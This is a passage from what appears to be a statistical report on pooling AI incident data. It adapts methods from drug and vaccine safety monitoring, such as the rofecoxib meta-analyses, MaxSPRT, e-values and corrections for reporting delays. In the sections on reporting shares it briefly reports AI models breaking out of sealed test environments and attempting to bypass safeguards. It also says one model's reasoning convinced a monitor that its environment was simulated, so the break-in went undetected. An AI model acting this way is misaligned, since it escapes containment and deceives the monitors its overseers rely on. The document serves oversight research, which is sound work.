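A consortium could still pool results from evaluations that ended this way if it received every run, not just the final estimate. It would also need a separate null hypothesis for each task, because the tool may stop easy tasks sooner than hard ones, and the overall success rate would then depend partly on which tasks got the most runs.

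## What drug and vaccine monitoring shows about speed

Past drug and vaccine safety cases can show whether pooling data gives earlier warnings. The best known is rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx. The FDA approved it in 1999, and about 80 million people had taken it by the time Merck withdrew it on 30 September 2004. APPROVe, a trial testing whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the colon, had just found that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. FDA researchers estimated that more than 27,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States between 1999 and 2003 would have been avoided if patients had taken a similar drug instead.

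### Adding up the rofecoxib trials

Five weeks after the withdrawal, a team led from the University of Berne published a cumulative meta-analysis, which recalculates the pooled result each time another trial's data become available. By the end of 2000, the trials had recorded 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients. The risk of a heart attack was 2.30 times as high with rofecoxib as with a placebo or another painkiller (95% interval 1.22 to 4.33). The team concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

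Nearly half of the 52 heart attacks came from a single trial, VIGOR, which compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen. Before VIGOR, the pooled trials showed no sign of a problem, with a p-value of 0.86. Adding VIGOR lowered the p-value to 0.07, and three more trials in the same year lowered it to 0.01. According to FDA files, VIGOR alone showed a fivefold increase in heart attacks. Its researchers attributed this to naproxen protecting the heart, so people agreed there was a difference but disagreed about what it meant.

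The Berne team made two arguments against the naproxen explanation. First, it pooled 11 observational studies of naproxen, which suggested that the drug reduced heart attacks by only about 14%. That would make a harmless drug look about 1.16 times as risky as naproxen, far less than the ratio VIGOR found. Second, the team found no significant difference in rofecoxib's relative risk between the trials that used naproxen and the others. This second argument is weak because the trials against placebo had few heart attacks. Their ratio was 1.04, with an interval from 0.34 to 3.12, so rofecoxib could have been harmless or tripled the risk.

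In 2009, Joseph Ross of Mount Sinai School of Medicine and his colleagues avoided this problem by pooling only placebo-controlled trials, which excluded VIGOR. They counted deaths and cardiovascular events caused by blood clots in 30 trials. The data available in June 2001, more than three years before the withdrawal, showed a 35% higher risk with rofecoxib (interval 1.00 to 1.96, p = 0.05).

Nobody outside Merck and the FDA could have done this analysis in 2001. MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* reported that six of the trials were unpublished and became known only because patients sued Merck. Those six enrolled 36% of the patients in placebo-controlled trials before APPROVe.

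A Merck spokesman told MDedge that the study "used flawed methods and reached incorrect conclusions", but the article gives no details of the flaws. Ross and his co-authors were all working, or had worked, as consultants for people suing Merck, which gave them a reason to prefer an early date. The Berne team declared no conflict of interest and found an early increase in a partly different set of trials, so the main finding doesn't depend on trusting Ross's team.

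Merck had also pooled its own trials. One of its meta-analyses found no increase in cardiovascular risk, and another found an increase only in comparison with naproxen. The Berne team suspected that Merck's choice of outcomes had diluted the effect. In the Berne data, the ratio was 2.24 for heart attacks but 1.55 for all serious cardiovascular events. An AI consortium could dilute a signal in the same way by counting serious breakouts together with many trivial incidents. The heart attack ratio also varied with who judged the cases. It was 3.88 in trials where an outside committee reviewed them and 0.79 in the others.

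The head start of three years or more also somewhat overstates the advantage of pooling, because it compares a statistical warning with the drug's withdrawal. The FDA had already added a warning about heart attacks and strokes to the drug's label in April 2002. The Berne analysis would have come about 16 months before that label change, and Ross's about 10 months before it.

### The same trials with a limit on false alarms

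Neither team corrected for repeated testing. Someone who had updated the Berne analysis after every trial would have tested the data 13 times by the end of 2000, so a p-value of 0.01 is weaker evidence than it seems.

The next table shows roughly what anytime-valid methods would have given. The figures are derived from the published estimates and intervals, and neither team calculated them. The anytime-valid intervals extend 3.04 standard errors on each side of the estimate, as in ter Schure and colleagues' 2026 paper. The last two columns give e-values for a bet on a harmful effect of a size chosen in advance.

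| Data | Risk ratio and ordinary 95% interval | Anytime-valid interval | Score if betting on a doubling | Score if betting on a 50% rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berne, end of 2000 | 2.30 (1.22–4.33) | 0.86–6.1 | 25 | 12 |
| Berne, end of 2001 | 2.24 (1.24–4.02) | 0.90–5.6 | 35 | 15 |
| Ross, June 2001 | 1.35 (1.00–1.96) | 0.80–2.3 | 0.3 | 4 |
| Ross, April 2002 | 1.39 (1.07–1.80) | 0.93–2.1 | 0.5 | 18 |
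| Ross, September 2004 | 1.43 (1.16–1.76) | 1.03–2.0 | 2 | 260 |

The anytime-valid interval for the Berne data always includes 1, the value for no effect. For Ross's data, it excludes 1 only in September 2004, the month Merck withdrew the drug. The published figures don't show whether it would have excluded 1 at some point between April 2002 and September 2004, but it no longer gives a signal before the label warning. The BCG project had the same problem with its wider interval.

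E-values warn earlier when the bet is close to the true increase in risk. On the Berne data, a bet on a doubling would have passed the threshold of 20 by the end of 2000, so an anytime-valid monitor could have raised the alarm as early as the ordinary analysis. A bet on a 50% rise would not have reached 20 even a year later. On Ross's data, the bet on a 50% rise does better. The bet on a doubling was at only 2 in September 2004, when the evidence of harm was overwhelming, because the true increase was too far below a doubling.

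Nobody knew in 1999 which of the two bets to make. Splitting the stake equally between them gives a score of 18 on the Berne data at the end of 2000, just short of an alarm, and 25 at the end of 2001. The alarm would still have come a few months before the label warning.

Even that is probably optimistic. The threshold of 20 allocates the whole 5% error rate to harm. The anytime-valid intervals divide it between harm and benefit, which corresponds to a threshold of 40, and no score from the Berne data reaches 40. The Berne team also chose heart attacks as its main outcome after VIGOR had drawn attention to them. If a monitor had tracked all serious cardiovascular events instead, the bet on a doubling would have scored about 5 on the full Berne data. A monitor tracking ten outcomes separately would have needed a threshold of 200.

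So pooling did allow an earlier warning in this case, but a strict limit on false alarms could have delayed it enough to lose most or all of the head start. Whether that is a good argument against the limit depends on how many other drugs would have set off false alarms under a looser rule, which we can't learn from a single famous disaster.

### Two reconstructions from health records

Researchers could also have pooled data from outside trials. Doctors who suspect that a drug has harmed a patient can report it to the authorities, and the World Health Organization collects such reports from more than 100 countries in a database called VigiBase. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) compared VigiBase with the health records of about 30 million Europeans.

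VigiBase gave no early warning. It received its first report of a heart attack with rofecoxib as the suspected cause in late 2003, and its data passed the usual threshold for a signal in the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal. It eventually had 2,422 reports, and about 93% of these heart attacks had happened before the withdrawal, but people reported them afterwards. Patadia and colleagues found a signal in the health records in the third quarter of 2000, when heart attacks were 4.5 times as common during rofecoxib use as without it.

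That signal rested on fewer than 50 heart attacks, and the ratio later settled at around 2. The method didn't adjust for other differences between the two groups, and people who need strong painkillers may have more heart attacks anyway. Patadia and colleagues acknowledge this and note that researchers typically get such records six months to a year late, which would have delayed the signal to 2001.

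A second reconstruction, using British family doctors' records, found a later signal. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) studied heart attacks, strokes and heart failure in people who had ever taken rofecoxib. They examined what they would have found with the first one, two, three, four or five years of data after the drug's British launch in May 1999.

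Their answer depends on the study design:

- A nested case-control study compares patients who had one of these events with similar patients who hadn't. It first showed a significant increase with three years of data, up to May 2002. The ratio was 1.46 (interval 1.18 to 1.81). With two years of data it was almost the same, 1.48, but the interval still included 1.
- A case-crossover study compares each patient's last three months before the event with earlier periods in the same patient's life. It showed a significant increase with two years of data, up to May 2001, with a ratio of 3.94 (interval 1.88 to 8.25).

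The first design would have given no head start, since May 2002 was a month after the FDA's label warning. The second would have given a signal almost a year before the warning. But Moslemzadeh and colleagues compared the two designs in hindsight. A regulator who ran both and believed whichever gave a signal first would have two chances of a false alarm. The case-crossover result may also be too high. Use of a new drug is growing, so patients are more likely to be taking it in the most recent three months than earlier, even if it does no harm. With all five years of data, the ratio was 1.83.

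A limit on false alarms would have mattered less in these records than it did in the trials. Both intervals still exclude 1 when widened to 3.04 standard errors, though the case-control interval only narrowly. The studies had thousands of cases by the end, and with that much data, the choice of comparison group matters more than the choice of threshold.

### How vaccine monitors look every week

Vaccine monitoring routinely does the kind of checking that could have revealed the harm from rofecoxib. In 1990, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention set up the Vaccine Safety Datalink with several health insurers to pool their members' medical records. Since 2005, the Datalink has used rapid cycle analysis, which tests the accumulating records every week or month for possible harms chosen in advance.

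The first version used the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in 1945. Like the pooled score for the four AI developers, it requires the analyst to choose in advance how large a rise to bet on. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, an account of how the Datalink built its system, says this test suited weekly checks and seemed more sensitive than the alternatives. But as the rofecoxib scores show, betting on the wrong size of rise can mean missing a real one.

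The maximized sequential probability ratio test, or MaxSPRT, doesn't require that choice. At each look, it uses whichever rise fits the data best. If N cases have occurred and the old rate predicts L, the logarithm of its score is

N × ln(N/L) − (N − L),

as long as N is greater than L, and otherwise zero. For example, with 18 cases instead of the expected 6, a bet on a doubling has a score of about 650. The best-fitting rise is a tripling, so the MaxSPRT score is about 2,400.

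Because this bet depends on data already seen, the score isn't an e-value, so its threshold doesn't come from Ville's inequality. Instead, statisticians calculate a threshold that keeps the false-alarm probability at 5% up to a planned end of monitoring. This makes MaxSPRT continuous but not anytime-valid. That limitation is acceptable for vaccine monitoring because the size of a vaccination campaign is fairly predictable.

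In *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance*, Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues (2025) reviewed 18 rapid cycle analyses of vaccines published between 2018 and July 2024. Ten analyses tested the data weekly and five monthly. Eleven used some form of probability ratio test. Only six followed up their signals with a more rigorous study, although others may have published such work separately. The reviewers all worked for the vaccine maker Pfizer.

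They found no rapid cycle analysis of any medicine other than vaccines. One reason they suggest is that harm from a vaccine usually appears within a short, known period after injection, while a drug may take months or years to cause harm. Another is that millions of healthy people get a new vaccine within weeks. Breakouts by AI agents resemble vaccine reactions because they happen during a run and the number of runs is huge. Slower harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot, are more like drug side effects.

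The results of rapid cycle analysis have been mixed:

- It found an increased risk of seizures in young children after a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, and doctors began to give the chickenpox vaccine separately.
- When voluntary reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, rose after the introduction of a meningitis vaccine, it found no link, which supported continuing the vaccinations.
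- It signalled a fivefold risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome soon after the introduction of the shingles vaccine Shingrix, but the excess didn't last as more data came in.

Gandhi and colleagues warn that such early signals can arise because the first people vaccinated are often at higher risk than those vaccinated later. The same could happen with AI if the first users of a new model make the heaviest demands on it.

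An outdated baseline can mislead a monitor too. While testing their system, the Datalink's developers compared an old whooping cough vaccine with its newer replacement. They expected more seizures with the old one, as earlier trials had found, but the data showed fewer. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, recorded seizure rates had changed a lot over time, most likely because clinics had got better at collecting data. This probably made the newer vaccine look riskier than it was.

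Weekly tests can also use data that are months old. Some Datalink studies wait 12 weeks so that the records are nearly complete, and *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that most sequential tests assume past data never change.

For drugs, the delays were longer. *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) ran MaxSPRT on old data from nine health plans, testing five known drug harms and two pairs of a drug and a condition with no known link. The test found four of the five harms after 13 to 39 months and raised no false alarms. A follow-up study, *Early adverse drug event signal detection within population-based health networks* (2009), loosened the rules on which patients and diagnoses to count. This added only about 10% to 20% to the data, but signals tended to come 10 to 16 months earlier.

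That is a bigger improvement than the extra data alone should produce. If data arrive 20% faster, a signal that took 39 months should take about 33. With so few drugs, some of the improvement may be luck. Still, changing the definition of a case saved far more time than continuous checking did in the four-developer example, where it saved six weeks over quarterly checking.

### A vaccine signal with dates

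South Korea had no rapid cycle analysis during its Covid-19 vaccination campaign, so Jeong, Cho and colleagues ran one retrospectively in *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* (2026). They applied MaxSPRT month by month to national insurance claims for over 43 million people, using only records that would have reached the database by each date.

The clearest result was for myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after mRNA vaccines. On 30 September 2021, the test gave a signal for people aged 18 to 39. Eleven had developed myocarditis after their first dose, compared with about 1.6 expected at the old rate. With the formula above, the logarithm of the score is 11.9. Jeong and colleagues got 8.2 because they tested against a moderately raised risk instead of no rise. On 14 March 2022, five and a half months after the signal, Korea's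 disease control agency announced, based on its own assessment of the evidence, that the vaccines could cause myocarditis.

A signal for anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, appeared on 30 April 2021. It would have saved no time, because the agency had accepted from the beginning that the vaccines could cause anaphylaxis. Two of the anaphylaxis signals disappeared after an adjustment for seasonal changes. There was no signal for heart attacks, or for an intestinal condition that the researchers included because vaccines shouldn't affect it.

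For a protein-based Covid-19 vaccine, the test signalled myocarditis six months before the agency listed it as a possible side effect. But that signal was based on two cases, fewer than the minimum of three to six that some vaccine statisticians recommend. The researchers also ran separate tests for each age group, vaccine type and dose without adjusting for the number of tests, so the chance of at least one false alarm was well above 5%.

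The five and a half months for myocarditis also overstate the gain in speed, because they compare a signal that only starts an investigation with an agency announcement made at the end of one. Insurance claims in Korea can take three months, and sometimes more than six, to reach researchers. If that delay had applied in full, it would have removed most of the lead.

Besides, Korea's first warning came from countries that had started vaccinating earlier, whose regulators reported myocarditis before Korea vaccinated its adolescents and young adults. Jeong and colleagues think those reports may have made Korean doctors more likely to diagnose the condition, which would have strengthened the signal and perhaps made it appear sooner. The warning from abroad is an argument for sharing data between AI developers, since one company may deploy a risky kind of system months before the others, but that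 argument doesn't depend on any particular statistical test.

### When each method is faster

The reconstructions use different data and different definitions of harm, so they can't show which statistical method is quickest. Simulations can show this because the true effect is known. In *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials*, Sokolova and Sokolov (2026) simulated trials with up to 200 patients in each of two groups. Treatment raised the success rate from 30% to 45%, and each method was allowed a 2.5% chance of a false alarm.

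An ordinary test repeated at 20 looks found the effect in 93% of trials and needed 74 patients per group on average. But the test also gave a false alarm in 15% of trials when the treatment did nothing. Valid methods took almost twice as long. The next table compares an e-value with an O'Brien-Fleming plan, the group sequential method with strict early thresholds. The averages count trials that never found the effect as having used all 200 patients per group.

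| Looks at the data | E-value finds the effect | Group sequential plan finds it | Average patients per group (e-value / group sequential) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, planned | 69% | 87% | 154 / 150 |
| 5, at random times | 68% | 87% | 160 / 158 |
| 20, planned | 72% | 86% | 139 / 140 |
| 200, after every pair of patients | 75% | 10% | 131 / 180 |

With a few planned looks, the two methods take about the same time on average, but the group sequential plan misses the effect less often. This is partly because the e-value's threshold is stricter than necessary here. It limits false alarms even in a trial that never ends, but these trials end at 200 patients per group, so the e-value's false-alarm rate at 20 looks is only 1.2%.

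Sokolova and Sokolov conclude from the last row that the ranking reverses under continuous monitoring. That result is doubtful because they tried to adjust the group sequential plan to a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, but the rate came out at 4.3%. The excess probably comes from the first few looks, when a handful of patients can produce an extreme test result. Under the usual normal approximation, a correctly adjusted O'Brien-Fleming plan would still find the effect about 86% of the time under continuous monitoring.

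This fits the proof in *Continuous versus group sequential analysis for post-market drug and vaccine safety surveillance* that a continuous design can outperform any group sequential one. For example, suppose a regulator raises an alarm if the four developers have 12 or more incidents by the end of the first quarter. If the twelfth incident happens in week seven, the alarm is already certain, so the regulator can raise it then. The warning comes six weeks sooner, and the probability of a false alarm stays the same.

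E-values are therefore slower because they don't assume a planned end, not because they allow continuous checking. A regulator that knows when monitoring will stop can calculate an exact threshold and still check continuously, as in MaxSPRT. Sentinel Initiative's *ICPE 2018 Sequential and SequentialDesign Workshop* (2018), from the FDA's drug monitoring programme, describes a move from strictly continuous tests to hybrid ones because, in practice, data usually arrive in batches. A threshold meant for continuous checking reserves some false-alarm probability for times when nobody checks the data, and this "alpha wasting" makes real effects harder to detect.

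The gap between the methods also depends on the size of the effect. In Sokolova and Sokolov's simulations with five looks, the e-value detected a rise from 10% to 30% in 98% of runs, and the group sequential plan detected it almost always. For a rise from 30% to 40%, the e-value's detection rate fell to 26% and the group sequential plan's to 55%. They also simulated a trial modelled on a real one, in which a steroid reduced deaths among Covid-19 patients from 25.7% to 22.9%. With 2,000 patients per group, the e-value detected the benefit in 31% of simulations, compared with about 54% for a single ordinary test at the end.

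The size of the bet matters as much as the choice of method. In the main simulation with 20 looks, the test detected the effect 72% of the time with the best bet. With a bet about a third as large, it detected the effect only 12% of the time, because the score grew too slowly to reach the threshold within 200 patients per group. With a bet 60% larger than the best one, it detected the effect 59% of the time.

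A group sequential plan or MaxSPRT would therefore be better for a pooled AI monitor with a known end date, such as a one-year study of a new type of agent. E-values make more sense if monitoring will continue indefinitely or if the regulator expects to check the data at unplanned times, such as after a scandal, and both seem likely for AI.

A regulator could also combine a group sequential plan with an e-process. Sokolova and Sokolov suggest using the plan for scheduled looks and the e-process for any others. If either can raise the alarm, the regulator has to split the permitted false-alarm probability between them. With a total of 5%, it might assign 4% to a three-year plan of quarterly tests and 1% to an e-process with a threshold of 100, which could continue after the three years end.

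## Missing, late and revised reports

Every calculation so far depends on the assumption that reported incidents rise and fall with real ones. But even developers who hide nothing overlook some incidents, find others months later and change their minds about a few. A threshold such as 20 limits only the false alarms that arise by chance, so it gives no protection when the way incidents are found or reported changes.

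### When the reporting share changes

The reporting share is the fraction of real incidents that somebody notices and reports. The number of reports equals exposure × true incident rate × reporting share. Dividing by exposure leaves the last two factors, so comparing a new period with an old one gives

apparent relative risk = true relative risk × (new reporting share ÷ old reporting share).

Suppose the four developers together have ten incidents a month and report 20% of them, so the regulator receives two reports a month. If the share reported rises to 40%, the regulator receives four, as it would if the risk had doubled, and the pooled score raises a false alarm after 4.2 months on average. Even a rise to 30% would trigger one after about 41 months. Collecting more data doesn't correct this error and strengthens the false evidence that risk has risen. Conversely, if the risk doubles while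 the share reported halves, the number of reports stays the same, and no statistical test of that number can detect the rise.

If the share of incidents reported is constant, it cancels out of the formula and doesn't cause false alarms, but the missing reports delay detection. At a constant 10%, the regulator would receive one report a month and would need 8.4 months to detect a doubling.

The share of cases that gets reported can be low even for serious illnesses. In the Valencia region of Spain, *Incidence of Guillain–Barré Syndrome Following COVID-19 Vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 Infection* found that doctors and patients had reported only about 28% of the cases in the health records. The share differed widely between types of vaccine, perhaps because one type had caused more public alarm. The study also cites earlier work that found shares from 12% to 64%, depending on the vaccine. A gap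 that wide could make one vaccine look five times as risky as another when both carried the same risk.

The formula also shows how better record-keeping could reverse the result of the Vaccine Safety Datalink's early comparison of two whooping cough vaccines. In an invented example, if the newer vaccine halved the risk of seizures but clinics had meanwhile tripled the share of seizures they recorded, the apparent relative risk would be 0.5 × 3, or 1.5. According to *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, the newer vaccine's expected advantage appeared once the developers had controlled for the trend over time. People monitoring AI incidents would usually have no earlier trials to reveal such a mistake.

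### What could move the share for AI

New laws are one likely cause of changes in the share of incidents that developers report. Developers that improve their internal reporting to comply with the New York and Illinois rules in January 2027 may report more incidents even if their models behave as before. But Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's law also gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, so the share could rise or fall.

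Better monitoring tools should raise the number of reported incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents, so better monitors could catch many more. The measures in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) include more thorough monitoring, which could increase the company's count for a while even if its models don't change.

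A new model can lower the share of incidents that get reported. Anthropic found that monitors reading a model's written reasoning after the fact would have caught the other break-ins it tested but missed the one by Claude Mythos 5, because that model's reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. If a future model's reasoning misleads such monitors more often, incidents could rise while reports fall.

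Publicity matters most for databases built on press reports. In October 2023 the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Abraham and colleagues found that self-driving incidents recorded in the AI Incident Database rose over the following six months because press coverage increased. Cruise's collisions fell to nearly zero in the collision reports that California requires. The rise in the database was small enough to be chance, so this case illustrates the problem but doesn't show how large it usually is.

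Retrospective searches are probably the most serious problem for a pooled monitor. Each incident doubles the pooled score, so the three that Anthropic found in July 2026 would have multiplied it by eight at once. Counting the six runs separately would have multiplied it by 64, enough to take a score of 1 past the threshold. One company's disclosure also prompts others to search. Matias and Zhang note that after OpenAI's disclosure, similar incidents quickly came to light at other firms. A pooled monitor can't distinguish several companies searching at the same time from a risk that has risen at all of them, which is the pattern that pooling detects best.

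The searches were still under way in September. Mills reported that the tens of thousands of incidents under review included failed attempts to bypass safeguards, and that the total could grow much larger. Dating each incident by when it happened would stop old incidents from piling up in the month of the search. But a company would still have reported a larger share of its incidents from the months it has searched than from the months it hasn't.

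### Why the latest weeks look safest

Even if every incident eventually gets reported, the most recent weeks look safer than they were because many of their reports haven't arrived. A developer has to find an incident, work out what happened and decide whether it counts before reporting it. The delay curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to press reports about self-driving cars implies that 59% of reports appear within 30 days of the incident, 74% within 90 days and 82% within 180 days.

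One way to handle late reports is to repeat the analysis after more of them have arrived. New York City's health department searches for disease clusters every Monday, using data from the four weeks that ended on the previous Saturday. A typical case takes five days to reach the department, so many of the latest cases are missing. *Refining Historical Limits Method to Improve Disease Cluster Detection, New York City* describes repeating the analysis of the same four weeks on each of the next four Mondays. This finds more clusters, but some are found weeks late.

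In the Korean study of Covid-19 vaccines, Jeong and colleagues instead corrected the expected count, multiplying the number of cases they expected in each month by the share that would normally have reached the database by the date of the analysis. The next table applies the same correction to the four developers, with invented delays. In this example, the regulator analyses the data on 31 March and has received seven reports since the start of the year.

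| Month | Incidents expected at the old rate | Share normally reported by 31 March | Reports expected by 31 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |
| February | 2 | 60% | 1.2 |
| March | 2 | 30% | 0.6 |
| Total | 6 | | 3.6 |

Seven reports look normal next to six expected incidents, and the uncorrected pooled score is 2^7 × exp(−6), or 0.3. The correction lowers the expected count to 3.6, which raises the score to 3.5. If incidents follow the Poisson model and their delays are independent with a known pattern, the reports follow a Poisson model too. The corrected score is then still an e-process and the usual limit on false alarms applies, but the correction can't make reports arrive sooner.

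It also relies on the delays staying the same. Suppose a new deadline speeds up reporting, so that by 31 March the regulator normally has all of January's reports, 90% of February's and 60% of March's. If the incident rate hasn't changed, it would receive 5 reports instead of 3.6, which looks like a 39% rise in risk. The 1.4 extra reports make the score about 2.6 times as high as it should be. This error is less harmful than a change in the reporting share because it doesn't keep growing, as the extra reports would have arrived later anyway. Jeong and colleagues guarded against such errors by comparing two earlier periods and using the one in which records had arrived faster, which gives a higher expected count and fewer false alarms.

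A control group doesn't remove the problem if the two groups' reports arrive at different speeds. Suppose a developer gives a new model to half its users, and people report the new model's failures sooner because they are more dramatic. The new model will look worse at first, even if both models fail equally often. Lindon and Kallus (2026), in *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry*, prove that the error in each group's own estimate can be treated as a martingale, meaning that its expected next change is always zero, but the error in the estimated difference between the groups can't, whatever order the information arrives in. They calculate a separate anytime-valid interval for each group and divide the permitted chance of error between the two. The result is valid for what has happened so far, but the slower group may still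 catch up.

### When one event changes category

Reports also change after they arrive. In July 2026 Anthropic described three break-ins as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. By September it had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned. A monitor that counted only misalignment incidents would have gone from zero to at least three, although no new incident had occurred.

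In *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data*, Silva and Maro use the term "anchoring assumption" for the usual belief that old data stay fixed. They show how much can depend on a single event. Suppose researchers compare the four weeks after a vaccination with the next eight. If the vaccine is harmless, each adverse event has a one in three chance of falling in the first four weeks. The researchers plan two tests with a total false-alarm probability of 5%, and the first test may use up to half of that.

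By the first test, four events have occurred, all in the first four weeks. The chance of this is (1/3)^4, or 0.012, so the researchers raise an alarm. Later they learn that one of the events happened in the control period. The chance of at least three of four events falling in the first four weeks is 0.111, more than twice the chance they had allowed for both tests together.

Many monitoring programmes freeze the data used in each test, even if the data later prove wrong, and some start again with a new 5% limit on the false-alarm probability. Silva and Maro find neither approach satisfactory. In their method, robust alpha spending, analysts state in advance the largest number of wrongly counted events they expect. The method then sets thresholds that keep the false-alarm probability within its limit even with that many errors. In the simplest case, it raises the threshold by that number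 of events.

The table shows their simulations for counts that follow the Poisson model, with a 5% limit on false alarms.

| Events wrongly counted | False alarms with no allowance | Allowance of 1 event | Allowance of 3 events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.8% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
| 1 | 8.5% | 4.7% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 7.7% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 17.0% | 12.8% | 4.7% |

An allowance of three events keeps false alarms below 5% throughout but delays warnings. If the risk has doubled and there are no errors, an alarm takes about 23 events on average instead of 16. At the four developers' doubled rate of four reports a month, the alarm comes nearly two months later.

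Silva and Maro also applied the method to real data on a medical product with a known harm. At the first test, 16 of 20 events had occurred in the treated group, the minimum for an alarm. Allowing for the loss of one event would have raised the threshold to 17 and delayed a correct warning. One event did disappear from the records some months later, but it was in the comparison group, so counting it had not made a false alarm more likely.

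They suggest choosing the allowance by repeatedly extracting data for the same period and measuring how much the data change. An AI regulator could do this by asking developers to resend each quarter's counts for a year.

### Recalculating an e-process

An e-process is easier to correct because it has no alpha budget to divide again. Its value at any time depends only on the data observed by then (*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, 2026), so analysts can correct the data, recalculate the score from the first day and carry on. In the four-developer example, deleting an incident halves the score from the date of that incident onwards.

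The 5% limit applies to the recalculated score as long as the analysts keep to the original betting rule and do not use the score to decide what to recheck. If they look for forgotten incidents only after a scandal, they raise the reporting share for that period. If they scrutinise incidents only when an alarm is close, they will delete mistakes that raised the score and leave mistakes that lowered it.

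If the score falls after the regulator has raised an alarm, whether the alarm stands depends on why the score fell. It stands if the old data were right and new data lowered the score. *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024) notes that one divided by the highest score so far is still a valid p-value. A score that peaked at 25 gives a p-value of 0.04, even if it later drops to 3.

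If the old data were wrong, the peak score must be recalculated from the corrected data. With 16 incidents after four months, the pooled score was 22. If one of these turns out to be a duplicate, the score for that date falls to 11. Unless the corrected score reached 20 on another date, the alarm no longer has statistical support. The regulator should announce this, though it may have good reasons to continue an investigation already under way.

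Recalculation can't undo a false alarm that people have already acted on, but the regulator can make such alarms less likely by raising the threshold. If the data never contain more than one wrongly counted incident at a time, the score is at most twice what it should be, so a threshold of 40 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5%. If they could contain two, the threshold must be 80. Each doubling delays detection of the four developers' rise by about four weeks.

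Analysts should also compare unchecked reports with all the reports received in earlier periods, including those later rejected, rather than with confirmed incidents alone. If investigators eventually reject a tenth of all reports, comparing unchecked reports with confirmed incidents makes the risk look 11% higher than it is.

### The public-health approach

Health agencies often work with late and incomplete case counts, and Abraham and colleagues adapted the agencies' methods to AI incidents. Their procedure corrects incident counts for reporting delays, divides them by an estimate of exposure and, where necessary, uses Google search data to adjust for media attention. It then assigns each type of incident to one of six phases. The early phases include no known occurrence, rare and rapidly expanding. In later phases, incidents are common or safeguards have made them less frequent and less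 severe.

They say incident databases can't measure risk, which they define as likelihood and severity together. Measuring risk would also require data on how widely people use the systems and what share of incidents gets reported.

A test of the procedure used self-driving cars, for which California's mandatory collision reports provide a check. The phases based on press reports matched those based on the mandatory reports in only 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Statistical adjustment didn't make up for the incidents that the press hadn't covered.

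Abraham and colleagues conclude that expert panels should decide which phase applies, with the statistics as one input. Their evidence that this works is weak. They read the press reports themselves and, with hindsight, chose Cruise's arrival in California and its departure as turning points. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so that more incidents mostly meant more driving. Safety monitoring can't rely on that assumption because it is meant to detect increases in danger.

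For deepfakes, the adjusted data rose to a higher level in March 2022, about a year before the raw number of incidents surged. The researchers identified this rise years later from the complete data, so it was not a real-time warning. They estimated exposure from the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had no mandatory reports to check the date against.

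### Keeping the share constant, or measuring it

Missing exposure data are the easiest gap to fill. The Datalink's health plans sent only five to ten variables a week, such as the number of people vaccinated and the number with each condition, so a useful report can be very short. But exposure data don't measure the share of incidents that get reported.

AI developers who keep their transcripts can run a new detector on old ones to check whether a rise in reports reflects better detection, which is rarely possible in medicine. If reports double in 2027 after a company installs a better monitor, but that monitor finds incidents just as often in the company's 2026 transcripts, the risk probably hasn't risen. Anthropic generally stores transcripts of its benchmark tests, so this is feasible at least for those tests. The method works only for incidents that leave traces in a transcript, and only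 if the company searches the right transcripts. Anthropic's first search didn't cover the right ones.

Where this isn't possible, auditors can estimate the share by comparing two independent sources. During the 2009 swine flu vaccinations, New York State looked for Guillain-Barré syndrome through both a network of clinicians and a statewide hospital database. *Guillain-Barré Syndrome Surveillance during National Influenza Vaccination Campaign, New York, USA, 2009* reports that the network found 91 confirmed cases and the database 130, with 81 in both. The network therefore found 62% of the database's cases. If the two sources miss cases independently, 62% is also a good estimate of the network's share of all cases, including those that neither found.

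For AI, outside reviewers could search a sample of transcripts for incidents and calculate what share the developer had already reported. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, already has wide access to Anthropic's transcripts for its investigation of the break-ins. But if the reviewers' tools miss the same kinds of incidents as the developer's, the calculated share will be too high.

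Audits also need many incidents. By a standard calculation, telling a 20% share from a 40% share takes about 80 real incidents before the change and 80 after it. At ten real incidents a month, the second 80 would take eight months to collect, but the pooled score would raise its false alarm after about four. Audits therefore work better for near misses and other frequent events.

A monitor could instead count only incidents that are hard to miss, such as deaths or major outages. The share reported is probably high and stable, but these incidents are rare, so a rise takes a long time to detect. Break-ins are too easy to miss to be included. Hugging Face noticed its own, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't detected theirs. Automatic records might be a reasonable compromise. For example, network equipment could log every connection from a sealed test environment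 to the internet, whether or not anyone considers it an incident.

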